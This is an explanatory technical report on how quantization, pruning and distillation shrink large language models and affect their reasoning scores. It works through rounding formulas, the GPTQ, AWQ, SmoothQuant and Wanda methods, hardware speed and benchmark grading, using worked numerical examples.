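# How weight quantization affects reasoning accuracy in large language models, compared with pruning and distillation

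## Weights, bits and tests of reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Larger models have too many weights to fit on hardware most people own. Model compression means making such a model smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

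Quantization, pruning and distillation can all reduce accuracy. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the three methods across more than 40 datasets and found that compressed models mostly keep their recall of facts, while their performance on problems with several steps drops much further. Quantized models were a partial exception. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the bits store, why people want to use fewer of them, and what the tests measure.

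### Weights, activations and tokens

A weight is one number in a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, and most of the work of running a model consists of multiplying such matrices by lists of other numbers. Those other numbers are the activations. They start as a numerical encoding of the text and change at every layer of the model. To get one output, the computer takes a row of the matrix, multiplies each weight by the matching activation and adds up the products. With weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 and activations 2, 1 and 4, the output is 1.0 − 1.2 + 1.2 = 1.0. Round the 0.3 to 0.25 and the output becomes 0.8; set it to zero and the output becomes −0.2. (These are toy numbers. A real row has thousands of weights, and some of the errors cancel.)

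The outputs of one layer are the activations that enter the next. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it could produce. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question. If it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, known as a chain of thought, it does more calculation in total and can use what it has already written. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of school arithmetic problems when it wrote a full solution, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. On harder competition problems, however, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring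 Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that their models did worse when they wrote steps first, because the steps were too poor to help. Later training changed this. Models that developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering are now called reasoning models, and even ordinary recent models often write steps without being asked.

### Memory and speed

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, 8 bits 256, and 4 bits only 16. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight (in formats called BF16 and FP16), and "full precision" here means that uncompressed version. Since a byte is 8 bits, a model with *N* weights at *b* bits each needs

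$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}.$$

A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB at 16 bits per weight, 14 GB at 8 bits and 7 GB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) lists the disk space of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at all three precisions.

| Bits per weight | Formula, 14 billion weights | Qwen2.5-14B on disk (Srivastava and colleagues) |
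|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 GB | 28 GB |
| 8 | 14 GB | 16 GB |
| 4 | 7 GB | 9.4 GB |

The quantized file takes up 9.4 GB rather than 7 GB because it keeps some parts of the model at 16 bits, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, and also stores the scaling factors that rounding needs. A nominal 4-bit model of this size therefore averages about 5.4 bits per weight. In comparisons, a pruned or distilled model "of the same size" could mean one that matches either figure.

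Papers abbreviate the settings. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. The formula covers only the weights.

Memory limits which models a graphics card can run. A card with 24 GB cannot hold the 16-bit version of the 14-billion-weight model, but it can hold the 8-bit version. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take 350 GB at 16 bits and so need at least five 80 GB graphics processors. By the same calculation, the weights would take 87.5 GB at 4 bits and fit on two.

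Memory also governs speed. To produce one token, the processor must fetch every weight from memory, but it performs only one multiplication and one addition with each. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works this out for an ordinary desktop or server processor, which can perform about a trillion operations per second but fetch only about 50 GB per second. Such a processor would need 20 operations per byte fetched to reach its full arithmetic speed. A 4-bit weight requires two operations for half a byte, or 4 per byte, and a 16-bit weight requires only 1 per byte. The arithmetic therefore takes much less time than the fetching, and the time per token is close to the size of the weights divided by the memory speed.

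For the 14-billion-weight model on that processor, this gives 0.56 seconds per token at 16 bits and 0.14 at 4 bits. A 1,000-token chain of thought would take a little over nine minutes at 16 bits and about two minutes and twenty seconds at 4 bits.

Graphics processors have much faster memory, but the same imbalance holds. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, which has to move 140 GB of weights to generate a single token and less than 1.4 GB of everything else. When the processor reads the user's prompt, it handles all the tokens together and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic limits the speed instead, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But generation takes up most of the response time, and *BOOST* (2026) notes that its share is growing with reasoning models. People who run long chains of thought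 therefore often have the most to gain from smaller weights, which is one reason the effect on reasoning matters so much.

The rule "half the bytes, half the time" has limits, though. *LazyWeights* (2026) writes the time for one pass through the weights as

$$t \approx \max\left(\frac{S}{\beta},\ t_{\text{arith}}\right) + \frac{S_{\text{st}}}{\beta_{\text{st}}},$$

where *S* is the number of bytes of weights, *β* the speed of memory and *t*<sub>arith</sub> the time the arithmetic takes. The last term is for weights that do not fit in memory, which the computer must fetch from much slower storage. If quantization makes a model fit that did not fit before, this term vanishes and the gain can be far more than proportional. If arithmetic is already the slower part, fewer bytes bring almost nothing.

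Fast hardware also falls short of the speed its memory would predict. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time, and found that Nvidia's L4 processor reached about 81% of its peak memory speed, while the much faster H100 reached 27%. A prediction from peak speed alone overstates the possible speedup on the H100 by a factor of about three.

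While generating text, a model also keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache, and rereads them for every new token. Quantizing the weights does not shrink this cache. It is tiny compared with the weights in short conversations, but with very long texts it can match or exceed their size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

### Tests that require a worked solution

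Researchers measure reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The most common one for arithmetic is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. The steps give 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 per person. Problems take two to eight such steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The difficulty for a model is getting every step right. A model that got each step right 98% of the time and never corrected a mistake would solve 96% of two-step problems but only 85% of eight-step ones.

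MATH, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from high-school math competitions, graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. There is one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colors, so the answer is 7. As a rough gauge of difficulty, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to university students, who worked without calculators. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

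Most compression papers use MATH-500, a smaller version of the MATH test set. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To get more training data, they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500.

The hardest mathematics test in regular use is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America sets 15 questions to be answered in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems* opens with one of the easier questions, in which Aya walks 9 kilometers and spends *t* minutes in a coffee shop. The outing takes 4 hours if she walks at *s* kilometers per hour and 2 hours 24 minutes at *s* + 2, and the contestant must find how many minutes it takes at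 *s* + ½. The 1.6-hour difference between the two outings means that *s* is 2.5, so the coffee stop lasts 24 minutes. At 3 kilometers per hour the outing therefore takes 204 minutes, which is also the answer in Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME I Problem 1*.

In all these tests, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and ignores the working. For MATH, the model has to put its answer in a marked box, and the program allows for harmless differences, such as 0.5 instead of ½. Lightman and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still earn full credit. Lucky guesses are rare, however, and a blind guess on AIME is right one time in a thousand.

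### Tests with options to choose from

The other common tests are multiple choice. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 questions from school science exams, usually with four options. One question asks which property of a mineral a person can identify just by looking at it, and the options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. It is in the harder Challenge set because two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched the web for matching sentences, and the other counted which words occur together ("mineral" often appears near "hardness"). A question about what a barometer measures is in the Easy set because many sentences contain the answer.

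The questions in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) have five options each and require no scientific knowledge. Crowd workers wrote them, and one example is where on a river a person can stand to watch water fall and stay dry. The choices are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a stream and the bottom, and the answer is the bridge. People score about 89%. The task in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is to choose the likeliest of four continuations to a description of an everyday event. In one example, a woman is chasing a dog outdoors to bathe it, and in the right continuation she gets it wet before it escapes again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that other models misclassified as correct. People score over 95%.

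GPQA-Diamond is much harder. It has 198 four-option questions in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers chose them from a set of 448, keeping a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most skilled people from other fields got it wrong. On the full set, those outsiders scored 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question with web access. This report gives no sample question because published ones may leak into the training data of later models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not even paraphrase the questions, for the same reason. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology, and suggests that many of the physics problems need several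 mathematical steps, while the others depend more on knowledge.

### Why the form of the answer matters

A model can take a multiple-choice test without writing anything. The testing software can append each option to the question, compute the probability the model assigns to it, and count the most probable option as the model's choice. Talmor and colleagues used this method for one of their baselines, and it remains common for HellaSwag and ARC. Compression can change all of a model's probabilities and still leave the right option ranked highest. On GSM8K or AIME, the model has to produce dozens or thousands of tokens in a row, and one bad token can spoil the rest. GPQA-Diamond falls in between, since researchers usually let the model write a chain of thought but score only the letter it picks.

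Guessing on multiple-choice tests adds to the difference. Von Rad and colleagues report how much of its original score a compressed model retains, a measure that can hide a fall to chance level. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond at full precision and 23.3% after pruning removed half its weights. It retained 70% of its score, but random guessing scores 25%, which would count as 75% retention. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, the same pruning lowered the model's score from 76.8% to 19.5%. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the higher retention on GPQA-Diamond to its multiple-choice format, and the pruned model's near-chance score supports that explanation.

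Grading software can affect a reasoning score as much as the model does. Srivastava and colleagues had people grade Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 100 GSM8K problems and got 81% correct. On the same problems, a widely used testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, gave 22%, and their own pattern-matching script gave 84%. On ARC's Challenge set, the script gave 6% and the human graders 82%, because the model did not phrase its choices in a form the script could match. Compression can damage a model's ability to follow a format, so some of the apparent loss in reasoning may be correct answers that the software missed. Comparisons are safest when the same software grades both the full-precision model and its compressed version.

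Scores on small benchmarks are also noisier. The two AIME papers of a given year contain 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half the questions right on average, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points on 30 AIME questions, 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on a thousand GSM8K problems. The uncertainty in the difference between two models is smaller when both answer the same questions, but a gap of two or three points on one year's AIME is still weak evidence of a real difference.

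## How a model's weights are rounded to 8 or 4 bits

The simplest way to quantize a trained model is round-to-nearest, which replaces each weight with the closest value on an evenly spaced grid. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods for 4-bit weights, keep the grid but use sample text to reduce the harm from rounding. All three are post-training methods, unlike quantization-aware training, which trains a model to tolerate simulated rounding. Researchers usually apply the three methods to the large matrices inside the layers, which hold most of the weights, and leave the rest at 16 bits.

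### Round-to-nearest

The computer stores a small integer *q* for each weight *w*, together with a scale *s* that several weights share. With *b* bits, in the symmetric version that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, use,

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\,-Q,\,Q\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{Q}, \qquad Q = 2^{b-1}-1.$$

The restored weight is *s* × *q*, where *q* is the stored integer and *s* is the scale. The scale is the largest absolute weight divided by *Q*, which is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits, so the weight with the largest absolute value maps to *Q* or −*Q*. For the four weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.48, the scale is 0.48/127 = 0.0038 at 8 bits and 0.48/7 = 0.0686 at 4 bits.

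| Weight | 8-bit integer | Restored | Error | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 82 | 0.3099 | −0.0001 | 5 | 0.3429 | +0.0329 |
| −0.12 | −32 | −0.1209 | −0.0009 | −2 | −0.1371 | −0.0171 |
| 0.07 | 19 | 0.0718 | +0.0018 | 1 | 0.0686 | −0.0014 |
| −0.48 | −127 | −0.4800 | 0 | −7 | −0.4800 | 0 |

The rounding error is never more than half a step, but the 4-bit step is 18 times as wide as the 8-bit one. At 4 bits, the first weight falls at 4.52 on the grid, almost midway between two integers, so it rounds up to 5 and ends up 11% too large.

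No weight falls outside the grid with this scale, so clipping has an effect only if someone picks a smaller one. A scale of 0.40/7, for example, would narrow the 4-bit step to 0.057 but clip −0.48 to −0.40. For these four weights, the clipping error outweighs the benefit of the finer step, but a smaller scale can be worthwhile when a single weight is much larger than hundreds of others.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) used an asymmetric grid, which runs from the smallest weight to the largest instead of being centered on zero. Here it would span 0.79 in 15 steps of 0.053. The computer must also store an offset, called the zero point, with each scale.

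### One scale for every 128 weights

One large weight increases the rounding step for every weight that shares its scale. If a fifth weight of 2.4 joined the four above, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.34, and both −0.12 and 0.07 would become zero. Quantization software therefore divides each row of a matrix into short groups, commonly of 128 weights, and gives each group its own scale. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko et al., 2026) both used groups of 128 to test GPTQ and AWQ on reasoning models.

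The scales take up memory too. *MXCode* (2026) gives the general formula, in which *g* is the group size and *b*<sub>scale</sub> the number of bits in a scale:

$$\text{bits per weight} = b + \frac{b_{\text{scale}}}{g}.$$

Storing a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights raises the average size of a 4-bit weight to 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits, and adding a 4-bit zero point raises it to about 4.16. In a model with 14 billion weights, the scales and zero points take up about 0.27 GB, which would explain only a small part of the 2.4 GB by which the 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-14B exceeds its nominal size. Groups of 32 weights would need four times as much space for scales and zero points, about 1.1 GB.

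Smaller groups improve accuracy, especially at very few bits. Frantar and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, had a perplexity of 8.34 at full precision. At 2 bits, it had a perplexity of 9.58 with groups of 128 weights and 8.94 with groups of 32.

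The GPTQ paper also tested plain round-to-nearest with a single scale per row. At 4 bits, the perplexity of OPT-175B rose to 10.54, worse than that of the full-precision OPT-13B. At 3 bits, it rose to about 7,300, and the model could no longer predict text usefully. With GPTQ on the same grid, perplexity was 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

### GPTQ: making later weights absorb the error

Round-to-nearest keeps each weight close to its original value. What matters to the next layer, however, is the output. GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer and looks for rounded weights that keep this output as close as possible to the original:

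$$\min_{\widehat{W}}\ \lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_2^2.$$

*W* is the layer's weight matrix and *Ŵ* its quantized version. *X* holds the activations that enter the layer when the model reads the calibration data, one column per token. For calibration, Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from random web pages, and no examples of the tasks they later tested the model on.

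The method needs to know how the inputs vary together. That information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error, which here is simply

$$H = 2XX^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the sum of one input's squared values over all calibration tokens, so it is large where an error in the matching weight would greatly change the layer's output. The other entries are large when two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so that a change in one input's weight can offset an error in the other's.

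GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time. A column contains all the weights that multiply the same input, one from each row. After rounding weight *w*<sub>q</sub>, the algorithm changes the weights in the same row that it has not yet rounded, a set called *F*, by

$$\delta_F = -\frac{w_q - \text{quant}(w_q)}{[H_F^{-1}]_{qq}} \cdot (H_F^{-1})_{:,q}.$$

The numerator is the rounding error. The column of the inverse Hessian determines how much the algorithm adjusts each remaining weight to compensate for that error. The algorithm then rounds the next column of the weight matrix, which now includes these adjustments, and repeats the process until it has rounded every column.

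Suppose two of the four weights, −0.12 and 0.31, are rounded in that order. Their inputs are equally large on average but tend to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.5. Rounding −0.12 to −0.137 makes that weight 0.017 too low. By the formula, the other weight should fall by half as much, from 0.31 to 0.301. That moves it from 4.52 to 4.40 on the 4-bit grid, so it rounds down to 4, or 0.274, instead of up to 5, or 0.343. The second weight ends up slightly further from its original value than under round-to-nearest, but the mean squared error of the output halves, from 0.0019 to 0.00096 for inputs with a mean square of 1.

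The idea is older than GPTQ. Its predecessor, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the same update but chose the next weight separately in every row, always taking the one that would add the least error. It needed about an hour for an image model with 25 million weights, and its running time grew with the cube of the number of columns, multiplied by the number of rows. Three changes made the method practical for models thousands of times larger:

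1. All rows use the same fixed order. Frantar and colleagues found that on large layers the order makes little difference. Since *H* depends only on the inputs, all rows can then share one inverse Hessian, and the algorithm updates it once per column instead of once per weight. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096.
2. The algorithm handles 128 columns at a time and postpones the changes to the rest of the matrix until the batch is finished. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the processor moves far less data, which made the largest models about ten times faster to quantize.
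3. It computes everything it needs from the inverse Hessian in advance, with a standard and numerically stable procedure called a Cholesky decomposition. Repeated updates had built up small errors that, in models above a few billion weights, almost always ruined at least a few layers.

With these changes, GPTQ quantized OPT-175B in 4.2 hours on a single graphics processor. It loads one block of layers at a time, so the full-precision model doesn't have to fit in the processor's memory. Each block receives its inputs from the blocks already quantized, so later layers can correct some of the earlier error.

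*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) and *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) later identified GPTQ with László Babai's 1986 algorithm for finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. SparseGPT, a pruning method, applies the same kind of correction as GPTQ after setting weights to zero.

### AWQ: a finer grid for the weights that matter most

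AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) makes no corrections from one weight to the next. It grew out of an experiment in *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) that rounded a model with 6.7 billion weights to 3 bits but kept 1% of its channels at 16 bits. A channel is the set of weights that multiply one input, called a column above. Rounding every channel raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the channels with the largest weights at 16 bits lowered it only to 22.37, and keeping random channels did not help. Keeping the channels with the largest activations lowered it to 11.39.

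A matrix that mixes 3-bit and 16-bit weights is hard for hardware to process efficiently, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them instead. It multiplies their weights by a factor *s* greater than 1 before rounding and divides the matching activations by *s*, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. The rounding error in the scaled weights is about as large as it would be without scaling, but dividing the activations makes its effect on the output about *s* times smaller.

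Suppose that 0.31 is the weight with the large input. Multiplied by 1.5, it becomes 0.465, which is still below the group's maximum of 0.48, so the 4-bit step stays at 0.0686. The scaled weight rounds to 0.48, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.32, which reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.010. A factor of 2 would be too large, because the weight would become 0.62, the new maximum, and the step for the whole group would widen to 0.089. Lin and colleagues also found that too large a factor helps less. In the 6.7-billion-weight model, a factor of 2 for the important channels lowered perplexity to 11.92, while a factor of 4 lowered it only to 12.36.

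AWQ therefore searches for a compromise in each layer. It sets each channel's factor to the average size of its activations raised to a power *α*, tries 20 values of *α* between 0 and 1, and keeps the value that changes the layer's output least on calibration data. It also tests whether clipping the largest weights helps. The software can usually merge the division of the activations into the preceding operation, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

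Because AWQ takes only averages from the calibration data, the choice of text affects it less than it affects GPTQ. Lin and colleagues tested this at 3 bits by calibrating on medical abstracts and testing on company emails, and the reverse. Perplexity was higher than with matching text by 0.5 to 0.6 for AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 for GPTQ. At 4 bits with groups of 128, the choice of method matters much less. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B was 5.47 at full precision, 5.73 with round-to-nearest, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ.

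### Why activations are harder to round

Rounding the activations as well would let the processor multiply small integers, but a few activations are far larger than the rest. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that in a model with 6.7 billion weights, about 150,000 of these outliers occur in each passage of text, nearly all in the same six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

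*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that outlier activations are about 100 times as large as most others. If all activations share one scale, an ordinary channel can use only two or three of the 256 values that 8 bits provide. A separate scale for each channel would solve this. In a simulation on OPT-66B, per-channel scales gave an average accuracy of 69.4% on four language tests, compared with 69.5% at full precision and 32.9% with a separate scale for each token.

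Fast integer hardware cannot use a separate scale for each channel. Each output is a sum over channels, so a scale shared by the whole token can be applied once, after the sum. If each channel has its own scale, the processor has to rescale every product before adding it, which removes the benefit of using integers. *LLM.int8()* addressed this by multiplying the outlier channels at 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% at 8 bits. This preserved accuracy, but in tests by Xiao and colleagues it usually ran slower than the full-precision model.

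SmoothQuant moves part of the problem into the weights, which are easier to round. It divides each activation channel *j* by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor:

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

If *α* = 0.5 and two channels have activations that reach 100 and 1, with weights that reach 0.25 in both, the factors are 20 and 2. Dividing the activations and multiplying the weights by these factors makes both reach 5 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second. The activations now differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, and the weights also differ by 10, which is small enough for 8-bit rounding in both cases. The algebra is the same as in AWQ, but the aim here is to shrink the activations rather than to protect important weights.

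On OPT-175B, plain 8-bit rounding of weights and activations cut average accuracy on seven tests from 66.9% to 35.5%. With SmoothQuant, accuracy was between 66.4% and 66.8%, depending on how coarse the scales were. The best *α* for SmoothQuant varies by model, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.85 to 0.9 for Llama-2. Newer methods such as QuaRot mix the channels with a rotation, which spreads an outlier over many of them. For example, rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7), and a matching rotation of the weights leaves the output unchanged.

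### Integers and floating-point formats

An integer grid has equal steps between values. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that sets its precision, so the steps between values are small near zero and larger for larger numbers. A format's name gives its number of exponent and mantissa bits. E4M3, the usual 8-bit format (FP8) for weights and activations, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, with a maximum value of 448. The 4-bit format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

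With so narrow a range, 4-bit floating-point numbers need a scale for every small block. Two standards dominate:

- MXFP4 has blocks of 32 values with an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per value.
- NVFP4, from Nvidia, has blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, for 4.5 bits, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

Restricting scales to powers of two increases rounding error. The ideal scale for the four example weights is 0.48/6 = 0.08. NVFP4 can come close to this, but MXFP4 has to round it up to 0.125 to avoid clipping.

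| Weight | 4-bit integer | FP4, scale 0.08 | FP4, scale 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.343 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| −0.12 | −0.137 | −0.120 | −0.125 |
| 0.07 | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| −0.48 | −0.480 | −0.480 | −0.500 |

Four weights are too few to rank the formats, but tests on a real model gave the same order. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, with both weights and activations rounded to nearest. The model scored 85.1% at full precision, 84.8% with 8-bit integers and 84.7% with FP8. At 4 bits it scored 78.4% with NVFP4, 74.7% with integers in groups of 32 and 67.9% with MXFP4. The 4-bit losses are larger than with 4-bit weights alone because the activations were also rounded to 4 bits.

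NVFP4's lead seems to come mostly from its small blocks. When Egiazarian and colleagues used integers instead of floating-point numbers in NVFP4-style blocks, the score was practically the same, at 78.2%. In MXFP4-style blocks, integers did much worse than floating-point numbers, at 56.8%. A poorly fitting scale can leave almost half of an integer grid unused, whereas a floating-point grid still has fine steps near zero.

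According to Chen and colleagues, the better format depends on how far the largest value in a block stands out from the rest. When thousands of values share a scale, some stand out a lot, and floating-point formats have the smaller error. In blocks of 32, the values are more alike, and 8-bit integers usually do better than FP8, but 4-bit floating-point formats usually still do better than 4-bit integers. Calling a model "4-bit" is therefore an incomplete description, since block size and type of scale can matter as much as the number of bits.

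### What the processor computes

W4A16 stores the weights as 4-bit integers but computes with them as 16-bit numbers. Graphics processors have no instruction that multiplies a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit number, so they unpack each weight, multiply it by its scale and then do the ordinary 16-bit multiplication. Efficient software does this inside the processor, without writing the unpacked weights back to memory. W4A16 therefore saves only memory and the time it takes to fetch the weights, and it slightly increases the amount of arithmetic.

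That is enough when one user is waiting for text. Marlin, a widely used program for these multiplications, comes close to the ideal fourfold speedup for up to 16 to 32 inputs at once, according to *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025). Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when a server handles many users together or a model reads a prompt. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that the advantage shrinks at 64 simultaneous requests and is gone by 256.

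Under W8A8, the processor multiplies 8-bit integers directly, adds up the products as a 32-bit integer and applies the scales of the weights and activations at the end. W8A8 halves the memory for weights and can nearly double the speed of the multiplications. Xiao and colleagues measured smaller speedups for whole models, up to 1.56 times when reading a prompt and up to 1.42 times when generating text.

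With activations 2, 1, 3 and 1, the exact output for the four weights is 0.23. W4A16 gives 0.0686 × (5×2 − 2×1 + 1×3 − 7×1) = 0.274. W8A8 first rounds the activations to 85, 42, 127 and 42, with a scale of 3/127. The integer products sum to 2,705, and multiplying by the weight and activation scales gives 0.242. W8A8 is closer to the exact output, even though it rounds twice as many numbers, because its steps are much finer.

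Nvidia's Blackwell processors can also multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly, which makes W4A4 attractive. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the peak speed of this 4-bit arithmetic as four to six times that of 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the chip.

| Setting | Memory for the quantized weights, compared with 16 bits | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| W4A16 | Slightly over a quarter | 16-bit, plus unpacking |
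| W8A8 | About half | 8-bit, up to about twice as fast |
| W4A4 in NVFP4 or MXFP4 | Slightly over a quarter | 4-bit, four to six times as fast at peak |

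## How pruning and distillation make a model smaller

Pruning and distillation reduce the number of weights rather than the number of bits per weight. But researchers use "distillation" for two different procedures, and only one of them shrinks a given model.

### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. At 50% sparsity, half the weights are zero, so pruning the four weights in the rounding example (0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.48) would set −0.12 and 0.07 to zero.

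Small image models usually lose little accuracy at 50% sparsity, but large language models fail. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed the half of OPT-175B's weights with the smallest magnitudes, and its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. They could remove only about 10% of the weights this way before the model became much worse.

Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs. A small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies one of the outlier activations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the size of each weight by the size of its input. Their method, Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), gives each weight the score

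$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*. The second factor is the norm of input *j*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration data. The software removes the weights with the lowest scores. If the four inputs in the example have norms of 1, 2, 10 and 1, Wanda and magnitude pruning make different choices.

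| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | Keeps | Removes |
| −0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | Removes | Removes |
| 0.07 | 10 | 0.70 | Removes | Keeps |
| −0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | Keeps | Keeps |

For uncorrelated inputs, the squared output error is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights, which is 0.55 for magnitude pruning and 0.15 for Wanda.

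Wanda also compares weights only within a row of the matrix, so that every output loses the same share of its weights. Sun and colleagues used it to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26. Ranking the same scores across a whole layer gave 7.95, and magnitude pruning gave 17.29. Wanda needs very little calibration data, and reached a perplexity of 7.66 with a single passage of text.

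### SparseGPT: adjusting the weights that remain

Wanda leaves the surviving weights as they were. SparseGPT changes them to make up for the missing ones, with the same update that GPTQ uses after rounding, except that the new value of the weight is zero. Removing weight *w*<sub>m</sub> and adjusting the others in its row leaves an error of

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},$$

and SparseGPT removes the weights for which this error is smallest.

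The GPTQ example had two weights, −0.12 and 0.31, whose inputs had a correlation of −0.5. If SparseGPT sets the first weight to zero, it raises the second by 0.06, to 0.37, to compensate. This increase reduces the mean squared error of the output from 0.0144 to 0.0108.

Pruning removes different weights from each row, so rows cannot share one inverse Hessian as easily as in GPTQ, and an exact correction would require a separate matrix inversion for each row. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of the one they remove. Every row can then use the same sequence of inverses. In the first half of OPT-2.7B, the resulting error was on average about 20% larger than with the exact correction.

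The algorithm picks the weights to remove for 128 columns at a time. Within a block, it can remove more weights from some columns than from others, which helps to protect the outlier channels. Each choice also takes the earlier adjustments into account.

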